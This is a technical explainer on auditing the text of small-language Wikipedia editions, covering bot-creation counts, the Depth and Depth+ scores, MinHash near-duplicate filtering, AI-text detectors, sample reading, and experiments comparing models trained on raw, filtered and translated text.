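Wikimedia's statistics count an article as bot-created if its creator's account is in the official bot group or has "bot" in its name. Alshahrani and colleagues collected these counts in March 2023 for *DEPTH+*. Counting articles by declared bots such as Lsjbot this way takes almost no effort.

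Counts of bot-created articles miss mass creation from ordinary accounts, as in the Egyptian Arabic edition. By this measure, bots had created 0.01% of the Yorùbá edition and essentially none of the Ladin one. Yet the edition in Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps, had 130,202 articles and was among the most repetitive.

A more informative measure is the share of articles that each of the ten most productive accounts created, regardless of the flag. This would have picked out the two accounts behind the Egyptian Arabic articles and the one behind much of the Scots edition. However, it doesn't distinguish a prolific native writer from a prolific impostor, and it misses bad translations that many people paste in one at a time.

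Bots' share of edits is a poor measure of how much of an edition is affected, because bots do so much routine maintenance. In the Egyptian Arabic edition, bots had made 56% of the edits but created almost none of the articles.

### Depth and Depth+

Two published scores try to sum up this activity in one number. Wikimedia's depth formula simplifies to

Depth = (edits ÷ all pages) × (non-article pages ÷ articles)²

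Alshahrani and colleagues objected that bots inflate this score and that it ignores how many people take part. Their alternative is

Depth+ = administrators × (active users ÷ registered users) × (edits ÷ all pages) × (non-article pages ÷ articles)

where the edits, pages and articles exclude those that bots made. (A later paper by Tatariya and colleagues prints the last ratio upside down, so anyone calculating Depth+ should use the original.)

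The Vietnamese edition, where bots had created 58.22% of the articles and made 27.54% of the edits, shows how the two scores behave. It had 1,282,386 articles, 18,132,725 other pages and 69,812,540 edits, so

Depth = (69,812,540 ÷ 19,415,111) × (18,132,725 ÷ 1,282,386)² ≈ 3.596 × 14.14² ≈ 719

That was the eighth-highest depth of any edition. Without the bots' work, about 535,800 articles and 50.59 million edits remain. The edition had 19 administrators and 2,010 active users out of 905,163 registered ones, so

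Depth+ = 19 × (2,010 ÷ 905,163) × (50.59 ÷ 18.67) × (18.13 ÷ 0.5358) ≈ 0.0422 × 2.710 × 33.84 ≈ 3.87

The Depth+ formula gives only 2.15 even with the bots' articles and edits left in, so the large fall in the score doesn't come from removing them. Taking out bot-created articles raises the score, because it leaves fewer articles to divide by in the last ratio.

This makes Depth+ misleading for the editions that most need an audit. Cebuano ranks 300th of 320 by Depth but 49th by Depth+. The edition in Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist scripture, ranks 16th by Depth+, just ahead of Indonesian, although bots had created all but 16 of its 2,548 articles. Alshahrani and colleagues write that their score keeps bot-generated editions out of the top places, but the Vietnamese and Pali results seem inconsistent with that.

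They acknowledge that Depth+ can't detect mass translation. They also present the Greenlandic edition's place in the top 50 as a sign that the score treats small languages fairly. By then, Wehr had deleted most of that edition, leaving 242 articles, and having few articles raises both scores. Neither score is a good reason to trust or reject an edition's text.

### Exact duplicates

Next, a program computes a short fingerprint from the text of each article, leaving out the title, and counts the articles with the same fingerprint. This takes minutes and produces almost no false alarms.

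Removing exact duplicates should come early, as the Yorùbá edition shows. When Tatariya and colleagues did this, the edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles, many of them the one-word *Ìtokasí* pages. Nearly all of those had passed the bot check.

A single changed character gives an article a different fingerprint, so the check misses pages about different villages that are identical except for the village name.

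### Near-duplicates and MinHash

To find those pages, a program has to measure how much two articles overlap. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items that both texts contain divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

If the items are words, J is 1 for two texts with the same vocabulary and 0 for two with no words in common. Tatariya and colleagues discarded an article if its similarity to another article was over 0.85.

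The 6.1 million Cebuano articles form about 19 trillion pairs, too many to compare directly. MinHash avoids this by reducing each article to a short list of numbers:

1. A hash function turns every word in the article into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same word.
2. The program keeps only the smallest of these numbers.
3. It repeats this with other hash functions, say 128 in all, which gives a list of 128 numbers.
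4. The share of positions at which two articles' lists agree is an estimate of J.

This works because every word in the combined vocabulary of two articles is equally likely to get the smallest number. The two articles' smallest numbers match only if the word with the smallest number overall occurs in both, which has probability J.

The program then cuts each list into bands and compares only articles that match on every number in at least one band. With 16 bands of eight numbers, a pair with similarity J has a 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶ chance of being compared. This chance is over 99% at a similarity of 0.85 and about one in a thousand at 0.3.

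The threshold creates a blind spot for short articles. Suppose that two stubs have 20 distinct words each and share all but the name of the village and its population. They have 18 words in common and 22 between them, so J = 18 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.82, and both survive. (With 128 hash functions the estimate is typically off by about 0.03, so the program would occasionally remove one of them anyway.)

The same thing happens with real articles. The two Waray pages on *Culex* mosquitoes share 28 words and differ in three, so their similarity is at most 28 ÷ 34, again about 0.82. If the person who described one of these mosquitoes also described a third in the same year, the pages on those two would differ only in the name, and the filter would catch the match. In a large edition, a stub that the filter doesn't match with one page may therefore still match another.

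Longer template articles are less likely to be missed. Two texts of 100 distinct words each can differ in eight words and still have a similarity above 0.85, while two texts of 20 distinct words can differ in only one.

The choice of items matters as much as the threshold. Many programs compare runs of several words instead of single words, so that word order counts. A 20-word stub has 18 runs of three words, and changing two words in the middle can change six of them. The similarity of the village stubs then falls from 0.82 to 12 ÷ 24, or 0.5. A figure for "near-duplicates removed" is hard to interpret without knowing which items the program compared.

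Because an audit deletes nothing, auditors can try several similarity thresholds, such as 0.85, 0.7 and 0.5, and check a few of the pairs found at each. They should also count every article in a group of near-duplicates. If a filter would keep one of a hundred articles made from the same template, the audit should still count all hundred.

### Characters from other scripts

A script filter finds every letter from outside the writing systems that a language officially uses. The list of allowed scripts has to be complete, because a filter that is missing one would mark good articles as foreign. The edition in Konkani, a language of western India, uses three scripts.

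This step finds untranslated passages that the duplicate checks miss. In the Cherokee edition, for example, an article on carrion-eating birds has Cherokee words in otherwise English sentences. But Tatariya and colleagues found that most of the Latin letters in editions like Cherokee, Cree and Gothic came from placeholders, personal names and badly formatted links. A novelist's name in Latin letters doesn't make an article polluted, so it is better to look for long runs of foreign text, or for articles in which most letters are foreign, than to count every letter.

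This step is no use against English in editions that use the Latin alphabet.

### Length and variety of words

Simple statistics can show what a typical article looks like. These are some of the medians that Tatariya and colleagues report:

| Edition | Words per article | Different words | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 317 | 176 | 6.88 |
| Scots | 108 | 66 | 5.68 |
| Luxembourgish | 106 | 67 | 5.72 |
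| Breton | 89 | 59 | 5.57 |
| Cebuano | 88 | 46 | 5.11 |
| Yorùbá | 10 | 9 | 3.12 |

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict a word drawn at random from the article. If p is the share of the article that each different word makes up, then

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

If a ten-word article uses eight words once and one word twice, each of the eight has a share of 0.1 and the repeated word has a share of 0.2. The entropy is 8 × 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 3.12, the same as the Yorùbá median.

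The problem is obvious in the Yorùbá row. It is less obvious in Cebuano, whose articles are about as long as Breton ones but use noticeably fewer different words. These figures understate the problem in Cebuano because they measure repetition within each article, so a template with varied wording scores well even if it recurs millions of times. Variety across the whole edition needs a separate measurement, such as the MTLD score that revealed the problem in the Egyptian Arabic articles.

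The Scots row looks normal and almost matches the Luxembourgish one. Comparisons between unrelated languages can also mislead. For example, the median Inuktitut article has only 14 words, partly because Inuktitut words are long.

### What the filters found across Wikipedia

The script filter, which Tatariya and colleagues ran first, and the duplicate filters together removed 29.36% of articles and 11.68% of characters outside the English edition:

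| Filter | Articles removed | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign scripts | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact duplicates | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near-duplicates (MinHash) | 28.33% | 8.18% |

MinHash accounts for most of the articles removed, and most of those come from a few huge editions. Cebuano alone lost roughly 4.9 million of its 6.1 million articles (80%). The overall percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much of a typical small edition is affected.

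The four quality tiers run from Tier 1, which lost the least, to Tier 4. The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group editions by the percentages of their articles and characters that survived. They chose the final grouping after several runs and some manual inspection, so the tier of an edition near a boundary means little. Readers looking up an edition may also want to check the full list, because the paper's main text puts Twi among the poor editions while the list has it in Tier 1.

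To see whether the filters had found bots' work, they compared their results with the bot shares from March 2023. The more articles bots had created in an edition, the fewer survived (a correlation of −0.56) and the more MinHash removed (0.63). These are clear relationships, but far from perfect ones:

| Edition | Created by bots, March 2023 | Removed by MinHash | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 99.6% | 80% | 4 |
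| Swedish | 68% | 47% | 3 |
| Vietnamese | 58% | 58% | 3 |
| Dutch | 40% | 35% | 2 |
| Arabic | 40% | 15% | 2 |
| Acehnese | 0% | 54% | 3 |

Some of the mismatch may come from the dates, because the bot shares are an estimate from 2023 and the filtered text is newer. For example, one of the Pangasinan articles gives figures from a census of July 2024. The mismatch has a different explanation in the edition in Acehnese, an Indonesian language, which is repetitive even though declared bots created none of it.

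MinHash seems to be an inadequate stand-in for removing bot articles from the Cebuano edition, although Tatariya and colleagues conclude that it is adequate in general. The filter kept a fifth of the edition, about 1.2 million articles, but according to the 2023 count, only about 24,000 articles in the whole edition were created by someone other than a bot. Even if the filter kept all of them, bots would have created about 98% of the remaining articles.

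The tiers correlate more weakly with Depth+ (0.31), which is unsurprising given how that score treats bots.

Tier 1, the best tier, needs the most careful interpretation because it means only that an edition has little repetition and few foreign letters. It includes Scots, Greenlandic, Fulfulde and Igbo. Editors had deleted most of the false Scots before this dump, so the grade doesn't describe the 2020 edition, but these filters would have passed the older text too.

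### Detectors of AI-written text

Programs meant to detect AI-written text are one possible way to fill this gap. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on Wikipedia text in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The human-written passages dated from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Four language models produced counterparts by doing tasks editors might give them: writing a section's opening paragraph, summarising an article, and rewriting a biased sentence neutrally.

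The two main types of detector were trained detectors, which learn from labelled examples of human and machine text, and "zero-shot" detectors, which use no such examples and rely on clues such as how well a language model predicts the passage. Half of the test passages were human-written, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Trained detectors averaged 78% accuracy and zero-shot detectors 58%. The table gives the accuracy of one detector of each type.

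| Task | Detector | English | Portuguese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New paragraph | XLM-RoBERTa (trained) | 83% | 79% | 86% |
| | Binoculars (zero-shot) | 59% | 62% | 67% |
| Summary | XLM-RoBERTa (trained) | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| | Binoculars (zero-shot) | 61% | 69% | 66% |
| Rewritten sentence | XLM-RoBERTa (trained) | 61% | 64% | 59% |
| | Binoculars (zero-shot) | 52% | 54% | 55% |

The trained detector scored 86% on new Vietnamese paragraphs, partly because one of the four models, Mistral, often failed to follow the instructions in Vietnamese and produced text that was easy to spot. Without Mistral, the score falls to 82%. Vietnamese is the smallest language in the test, but it has over a million Wikipedia articles. A developer working on Fulfulde would have far fewer examples to train a detector on.

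*TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested 12 detectors on text from six generators in the same three languages. Earlier tests had mostly asked a model to write a whole article from a one-line instruction. Accuracy was lower on realistic editing tasks than on that easier test, by up to 32% for zero-shot detectors, 20% for ready-made ones and 10% for trained ones. The study tested the ready-made detectors only in English, because their developers had trained them mainly on English text.

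Detectors trained on realistic edits also recognised articles generated from one-line instructions, even in news and reviews. Detectors trained on such articles did badly on realistic edits because they had learned to recognise superficial habits of machine writing that the edited text lacked.

Neither benchmark included machine translation, the main source of AI text in many small editions. The 2025 paper describes detecting machine translation as important and underexplored. Both benchmarks also used models that developers have since replaced, so error rates on current models may differ.

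Even 78% accuracy is too low for judging single articles. Quaremba and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 5% of new Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated. At that rate, 1,000 new articles would include 50 written by AI and 950 written by humans. If the detector is right 78% of the time on both kinds, it would flag 39 of the 50 and 209 of the 950, so about 84% of the flagged articles would be human-written.

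The same detector could still help to estimate the share for a whole edition. If it flags a share d of AI texts and a share h of human texts, then

AI-written share = (share flagged − h) ÷ (d − h)

Here that gives (0.248 − 0.22) ÷ (0.78 − 0.22) = 0.05, the correct answer. But the result depends heavily on h. If the auditor believed h was 0.20, the estimate would be 8%. To measure h, an auditor can run the detector on versions of articles saved before ChatGPT's release. But in a small edition, some of those older articles may be machine translations, and nobody has shown how the detectors respond to them.

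### Reading a sample

No automatic check of the text would catch the invented Scots written before the clean-up. Such checks would also miss a fluent mistranslation pasted into a new page, unless a detector happened to flag it. Finding either problem requires people who know the language.

The readers should get a random sample of the articles that the earlier steps did not mark. If the sample came from the whole Yorùbá edition, about 60 of every 100 pages would be placeholders that need no reader. It helps to ask three separate questions about each passage:

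- Is it in the language?
- Would you ever write it this way?
- Is it true?

For the last question, readers need the cited source or, for a translation, the original article.

Two people should read each passage independently. Mixing in passages from a newspaper or a novel provides a further check. If a reader rejects those too, the reader may be objecting to a dialect or a spelling rather than to the edition.

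Suppose that readers judge 40 of 100 articles to be bad. The uncertainty from the luck of the draw is

standard error = √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

and 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 50%. That is wide, but it rules out both "a few bad articles" and "nearly all of it". A sample of 400 with the same result would narrow the interval to between 35% and 45%, for four times the work. More reading doesn't correct for readers who are too strict or too lenient.

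The auditor then has to add back what the earlier steps found. If 60% of an edition is placeholders and readers reject 40% of a sample of the rest, the total is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 76% of articles, with an interval of about 72% to 80%. The affected share of words could be far lower. The auditor can estimate it by dividing the words in the rejected articles by all the words in the sample, though one or two very long articles can change the result substantially.

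Sampling isn't always necessary. With 242 articles, the Greenlandic edition of March 2023 was small enough to read in full.

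## Filtering an edition and testing the effect on a model's language skill

After an audit, the developer has a dump with some articles marked as suspect and must decide whether to delete them. A model may still learn a few words from a page that is worthless to a reader, which matters in a language with little other text. Training the same model with and without the marked articles is the most direct way to test whether deleting them helps.

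### Three versions of one edition

This experiment needs three training sets: the raw edition, the filtered edition, and a random sample of raw articles the same size as the filtered edition.

Comparing a model trained on the filtered text with one trained on the raw text shows which text to use. If they score the same, the deleted text added nothing that the test could measure. If the filtered model does worse, either the filters deleted useful articles or the model needed more text. The random sample helps to separate these explanations. It is the same size as the filtered set, so a difference between the models trained on them should come from which articles each set contains. The difference between the random sample's result and the raw edition's shows the effect of training on less text.

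For this to work, everything else has to stay the same, including the model's design, its tokenizer and the number of training steps.

### Small models trained from scratch

Tatariya and colleagues trained small models on all three versions of the Wikipedia editions in 50 languages. Each model had about 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas current chatbots have billions. To produce the filtered version of an edition, they applied script filtering and removed exact and near duplicates.

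The researchers then trained each model further on labelled sentences from SIB-200, a test that sorts sentences into seven topics, such as sports and health. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would get about 0.14. They avoided tests built from Wikipedia, so a model couldn't score well just by knowing a template. These are some of the results, averaged over five runs:

| Edition | Tier | Raw | Filtered | Random sample |
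|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Yorùbá | 3 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Acehnese | 3 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Cebuano | 4 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Waray | 4 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Tatar | 4 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

In most languages, filtering changed the score by less than 0.05 in either direction. Raw and filtered text both averaged 0.61 in Tier 1 and 0.69 in Tier 2, while in Tier 3 the averages were 0.67 for raw text and 0.66 for filtered text. Tatariya and colleagues conclude that the deleted text was low-quality, but these averages show only that the models sorted sentences by topic about as well without it. Deleting a well-written article that repeats another one would have the same effect. The conclusion is safe for Yorùbá, since the filters deleted more than half of the articles, many of them one-word placeholders, and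 the score barely changed.

Cebuano gained the most from filtering, at 12 percentage points. The paper calls this a 12% improvement, but it is nearly a third of the raw model's score. The raw model did worse despite more training. Both models went through their text twice, so the raw model was trained on about five times as many articles.

Tatariya and colleagues credit the gain largely to removing most of the bot-generated content. But according to the 2023 count, bots had written nearly all of the articles that remained, so the benefit probably came from less repetition. Even the filtered Cebuano model did badly compared with the Hausa (0.78) and Igbo (0.77) models, though neither of those languages' Wikipedias is among the 100 largest.

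Other bot-heavy editions didn't gain nearly as much as Cebuano. Waray, where Lsjbot also worked, gained 0.01, and Tatar lost 0.04. Filtering such an edition probably won't bring a gain like Cebuano's.

### Problems with the random sample

The random samples scored much lower on average than the filtered editions, which Tatariya and colleagues take as confirmation that the filters removed the right articles. But some of the random scores look too low. Tier 1 editions lost the least text, so a random sample matched to the filtered edition should contain most of the raw edition and score almost as well. Instead, Hausa's score fell from 0.77 to 0.62 and Oromo's from 0.59 to 0.34.

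The paper doesn't explain these drops. If the researchers matched the samples by number of articles rather than words, the random samples would contain less text, because the filters remove mostly short pages. That might explain part of the gap in Tiers 3 and 4, but little of the gap in Tier 1. Until someone repeats the experiment, the comparison of filtered with raw text is more trustworthy than the comparison with random samples.

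However, the researchers trained one tokenizer on the raw text, for the raw and random models, and another on the filtered text, so a difference in scores could come partly from how the models split words.

Three further tests, mostly in African languages, gave similar results:

| Test | Raw | Filtered | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Sorting news by topic | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
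| Judging the sentiment of tweets | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

More than half of the gain on news comes from Oromo, where the raw model's score varied by ±0.30 between runs. All three versions did equally well on the tweet test, so it evidently depends little on the Wikipedia text.

### Adapting an existing model

Developers working on a low-resource language more often take a model already trained on other languages and continue training it. Tatariya and colleagues did this with XLM-R, a multilingual model from Meta, using Wikipedia editions in languages missing from its original training data. They compared the effects of raw and filtered text but did not include a random sample in the comparison.

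Extra training on Wikipedia text raised the average topic-test score across 29 languages from 0.59 to about 0.66, whether the text was raw or filtered. Filtering slightly lowered the score in nine of 12 Tier 1 languages but raised the Tier 3 average from 0.68 to 0.70. The score for Manipuri, a language of north-eastern India, fell from 0.54 to 0.38 with raw text and to 0.45 with filtered text.

For Acehnese, filtering had lowered the small model's score by 0.12, but it raised the adapted XLM-R's score from 0.45 to 0.53. Tatariya and colleagues suggest that a model that is already well trained can benefit from less but better text.

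This is plausible. The Acehnese edition had only about 13,000 articles, and filtering left about 6,000. A model trained from scratch has to learn every word and sentence pattern from those articles, so even a template page may help. XLM-R already knew related languages such as Indonesian and needed less text to adapt. For XLM-R, repeated pages might do more harm than good by biasing it towards a few fixed sentences.

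But the evidence for a reversal is weak. The small model's filtered score of 0.15 is close to guessing, and the random sample scored 0.23, so having less text can't fully explain the low score. With XLM-R, the raw score varied by ±0.13 between runs, which is more than the gain. For a small edition, it would be sensible to train on both versions before deleting anything permanently.

The researchers also tested the adapted models on Belebele, which asks multiple-choice questions about short passages. They trained the models on the task in English and then tested them in the other languages. Models adapted on filtered text scored higher in 16 of 17 languages, and the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.30.

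With four choices per question, guessing gives 0.25, so the raw models had learned nothing useful for this test and the filtered ones very little. The gains average about 0.05 in Tier 1, where the filters removed the least, and about 0.04 in Tiers 3 and 4. If removing polluted text had caused the improvement, Tiers 3 and 4 should have gained more.

### One model for 100 languages

In the last experiment, which imitated multilingual BERT, Tatariya and colleagues trained two models of about 100 million parameters on the 100 largest editions, one on raw text and one on filtered text. Both averaged 0.25 on Belebele, the score expected from guessing, so small differences between languages on that test mean little.

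They also used XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Random guessing would score 0.33. The average score fell from 0.44 with raw text to 0.43 with filtered text. Of the 15 languages, 11 scored slightly lower, three stayed the same to two decimal places, and only Urdu improved. German fell the most, from 0.46 to 0.43.

XNLI is a poor test of what filtering does for polluted editions, because it mostly covers large languages with good editions. It includes one Tier 3 language, Vietnamese, and none from Tier 4. The result does suggest that cleaning the Cebuano or Waray text won't noticeably improve a multilingual model's German or French.

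Tatariya and colleagues also tried stricter filtering. They removed articles with unusually low values on measures such as length, using a separate cut-off for each language, but found little gain over script filtering and deduplication. Some rules are worthwhile because they take almost no effort to apply. For example, Johnson and Lescak mention a multilingual dataset from 2020 whose makers dropped lists and disambiguation pages, which only direct readers to other articles.

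### Earlier evidence from Yorùbá and Twi

Researchers found problems with the text of small editions well before ChatGPT's release in 2022. *Massive vs. Curated Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages* (Alabi, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues, 2019) studied *word embeddings*, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. Facebook had published embeddings trained on Wikipedia for 294 languages, and few people had checked the ones for small languages.

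Many Yorùbá articles omit the accents and dots that distinguish words. *Owó* means "money", *òwò* means "business" and *ọwọ́* means "hand". Without these marks, all three become *owo*, and a model has to learn one meaning for all of them. The Twi edition contained English words, spelling errors, a mixture of two dialects, and sentences that sounded as if a learner had written them. Facebook's Twi embeddings covered only 935 words.

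Alabi and colleagues collected better text, including Bibles, novels and news, and had native speakers check its quality. They then translated a standard English list of word pairs and measured how closely each model's similarity scores matched people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and English embeddings trained on Wikipedia reached 0.67.

| Training text | Twi | Yorùbá |
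|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Wikipedia and web crawl | not available | 0.07 |
| Small clean collection | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| The same, plus some noisy text | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Everything collected | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The best curated collections scored nearly three times as high as Wikipedia alone. In Yorùbá, adding web text to Wikipedia gave worse results than Wikipedia alone. The researchers estimated that roughly 135,000 of the 150,000 words in the model trained on both belonged to other languages.

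But the collections differed in size as well as quality. The Twi Wikipedia had 5,820 words, and the Twi Bible was more than 100 times as long. The researchers also trained their embeddings with somewhat different settings from Facebook's.

Adding the Twi Wikipedia to the Bible even seemed to help, raising the correlation from 0.35 to 0.39. Alabi and colleagues say that the addition doubled the vocabulary and made the model less biased towards religious text. But their table shows over 8,500 new vocabulary entries, more than the total number of words in the Twi edition, so a setting probably changed too. With a second method, which makes more use of the characters in each word, the vocabulary grew by only about 1,000 entries, and the correlation still rose from 0.38 to 0.44. Polluted text can therefore be useful as a small addition when the only other training text is a single book.

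The Yorùbá column doesn't isolate the effect of Wikipedia in the same way. The noisy text added there was BBC news with incorrect accents, and the Yorùbá Wikipedia was only in the largest collection, along with millions of words from Jehovah's Witness publications.

Alabi and colleagues also tested multilingual BERT on finding names in Yorùbá news. It scored 27 out of 100, compared with 66 in English. Further training on their Yorùbá corpus raised the score to 56, and replacing the model's vocabulary with a Yorùbá one raised it to 60. This suggests developers can repair much of the damage in an existing model if they can find better text.

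The models and dumps are old. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) restates the original study's correlations, so it isn't a replication.

### A Cebuano model with almost no Wikipedia

In *CEBBERT*, Tan, Canlas and colleagues avoided the problem by using very little of the Cebuano edition to build their model. They compiled about 253,500 pieces of text, including Bible verses, news, children's books, stories and translations. Only 584 of these were Wikipedia articles, out of the edition's six million. They don't say how they chose those articles.

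They compared CEBBERT with multilingual BERT, which Google had trained on the Cebuano Wikipedia among others, and with DOST-BERT, which its builders had trained on web text. After further training on each task, the models got these F1 scores, which combine how many correct labels a model finds with how many of its labels are correct:

| Task | CEBBERT | DOST-BERT | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
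| Identifying illnesses from social media posts | 0.722 | 0.736 | 0.762 |
| Classifying figures of speech | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.830 |

CEBBERT was best on figures of speech, perhaps because it had trained on literature, and worst on illnesses. At least one of the four example posts from the illness data is in Tagalog, not Cebuano. Such posts would favour multilingual BERT, which had also trained on Tagalog.

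The models differ in size, design and nearly all of their training text, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the Cebuano Wikipedia. But the scores show that a small team can build a competitive Cebuano model with almost no text from it. Most low-resource languages have fewer other sources of text than Cebuano, and a developer working on Acehnese may not find 250,000 pieces of text outside Wikipedia.

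### Generative models

Tatariya and colleagues compared only encoders, which turn text into numbers that a program can use to classify it. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used generative models, which write text, to repeat the comparison of raw, filtered and random Wikipedia text in these languages.

Tatariya and colleagues tried to adapt generative models, including one from DeepSeek. Its prediction errors were already low within the first few hundred training steps, which suggested that it had seen Wikipedia before, although this isn't conclusive because template text is also easy to predict. Further training brought no improvement. If a model has already trained on the raw edition, training it on the filtered one doesn't test the difference between them, so a clean experiment has to start with an untrained model.

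The closest evidence comes from other kinds of text. Penedo and colleagues trained generative models on 350 billion tokens of web text per language, before and after removing near-duplicates. Deduplication generally helped, but how much it helped varied greatly between languages and was not clearly related to how much text a language had.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) tested German models and found that several passes over a small, high-quality selection beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered one. This matters for small editions because filtering them usually means repeating the text that remains. According to the paper, there is no fundamental reason why the finding shouldn't apply to other languages, but it tested only German. Unlike Acehnese, German has plenty of text to select from and AI models that can judge its quality.

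*MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a generative model trained from scratch for South Africa's languages. Its developers removed templated and low-information text from the training data, and the paper reports how many tokens remained after filtering and deduplication. Such counts show how much text a filter removes, but testing whether the removal helped requires comparing trained models.

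### What these tests miss

A model can identify the topic of a sentence from a few words, such as those for "goal" and "team" in a sentence about sports, even if the grammar is wrong. The raw Igbo edition scored 0.76 on the topic test, although volunteer editors think around half of its articles may be uncorrected machine translations. The editors may be too pessimistic, but it is more likely that the test is insensitive to bad grammar. A model trained on the false Scots could probably also sort sentences by topic quite well.

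The filters also miss bad translations and articles by people who don't know the language, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about the effect of removing them. Whether bad translations are still better than no text is a separate question.

A test of writing would be more informative. A developer could train small generative models on the three versions of an edition, using the same tokenizer and number of training steps, with the random sample matched by word count. Each model would then write replies or continue newspaper passages, and native speakers would judge the wording without knowing which model wrote each text. Repeating the training several times would show whether a difference is larger than the normal variation between runs.

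### How current models score

The best current models do very well on knowledge tests in Yorùbá. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each model's score on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 42 languages, as a percentage of that model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% in Yorùbá, Opus 5.5 96.3%, Sonnet 5.5 93.6% and the smallest, Haiku 5.5, 87.0%. In October 2025, Anthropic listed scores between 46.1% and 78.9% for its models at the time. The two sets of figures come from different translations of the questions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is clearly large.

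These scores measure understanding and knowledge, not writing, because a model can understand a Yorùbá question, work out the answer in English and choose the right option without writing any Yorùbá. Anthropic also ran the tests at the highest effort setting, which lets the models reason at length before answering.

Anthropic's table doesn't include Cebuano. The most detailed results are in *FilBench* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025), which tested 27 models on Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano. The models averaged about 86% on traditional language tasks such as finding names and classifying text, but only 17% on generation. The best model overall, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 46% on generation. All of these models are now old, and newer ones probably do better.

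FilBench's generation score also understates how well models translate. It measures how much a model's translation overlaps with a reference translation, and native speakers' translations scored only about 78%. In 47 of 100 sampled GPT-4o failures, the model wrote far more than the task required. The translation tasks run only from English into Filipino or from Cebuano into English, so no part of FilBench tests how well a model writes Cebuano.

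None of these scores can be attributed to Wikipedia alone. Miranda and colleagues note that the origin of training data is hard to trace, especially for closed models. They also found that larger models generally did better, and they assume that models transfer skills from one language to another. A model may therefore do well in Cebuano because it is large and has learned a lot of Tagalog and English, even if it trained on millions of template articles. A low score wouldn't show that those articles caused it, either.

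## Deciding whether machine-translated text is better than no text

A small edition may have no articles on vaccines or volcanoes originally written in its language. Translated articles, even with awkward grammar, supply words and subject matter that a model's training data would otherwise lack. Some researchers deliberately produce translated text for training. The filters tested so far leave most machine-translated articles in place, so developers have to decide separately whether to keep them.

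### The case for translated text

Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, translated English web pages into Hindi and Gujarati and trained small models on the results. To filter the translations, they first trained a tiny model on native text and discarded documents that it found hard to predict. These are the average scores on tests of language understanding, out of 100:

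| Training text | Hindi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 77.60 | 79.95 |
| Translated, unfiltered | 74.26 | 77.65 |
| Translated, filtered | 76.63 | 79.55 |
| Translated, filtered, then some native | 77.52 | 80.23 |

The models in the last row nearly match or beat the models trained on native text. But they also had 10% more training than the others, which may explain part of the gain.

Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) did this on a far larger scale in *MultiSynt/MT*. They translated 155 million English web documents that a quality filter had rated highly, about 100 billion tokens, into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. The Maltese portion has 178 billion tokens, while the largest comparable collection of native Maltese web text has 1 billion.

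They then trained models of about two billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of either translated or native text. Across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher on standard tests. These models matched the native models' final score after 28 billion tokens.

This gain doesn't show that translation improves text. The English documents had passed a stricter quality filter than the native ones, and Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could explain it. Many of the tests are also translations from English, which probably favours models trained on translated text. The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the scores vary by chance.

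Translated text can also help when adapting an existing model. *BYOL* continued training Google's Gemma 3 on Chichewa, a language of Malawi. The average score rose from 39.95 to 48.77 with raw native text, and to 49.60 when a language model cleaned up that text and the researchers added some English. Adding translations from English raised it to 51.82. Native text therefore improved the score about four times as much as translated text did, although most of the tests were also machine-translated.

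### What models miss

Idahl and colleagues looked more closely at Norwegian, using tests that Norwegians had written. Models trained on native text did better at completing idioms, at answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster, and on average across all 33 Norwegian tasks. Models trained on translated text did better on Norwegian versions of two English tests of common sense and science.

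Judgements of fluency were mixed. An AI judge rated the models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on native text in five languages. People preferred the writing of the models trained on native text in five of six languages, but they made only 482 comparisons, half of them in Swedish.

*Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (Velasco and Roque, 2025) reports a similar gap in Indonesian. The largest model scored 54.7 at detecting toxic comments when trained on native text and 45.2 when trained on translations. Further training on native text raised the translation-trained model's score only to 48.3. What counts as an insult depends on local usage, which is rare in translated English web pages.

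The most detailed comparison is by Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, who reversed the usual direction and trained models on text translated into English, because English has better tests. The 24 source languages were:

- Swedish, Icelandic and Faroese
- Ukrainian, Czech and Upper Sorbian
- Persian, Urdu and Northern Kurdish
- Hungarian, Estonian and Northern Sámi
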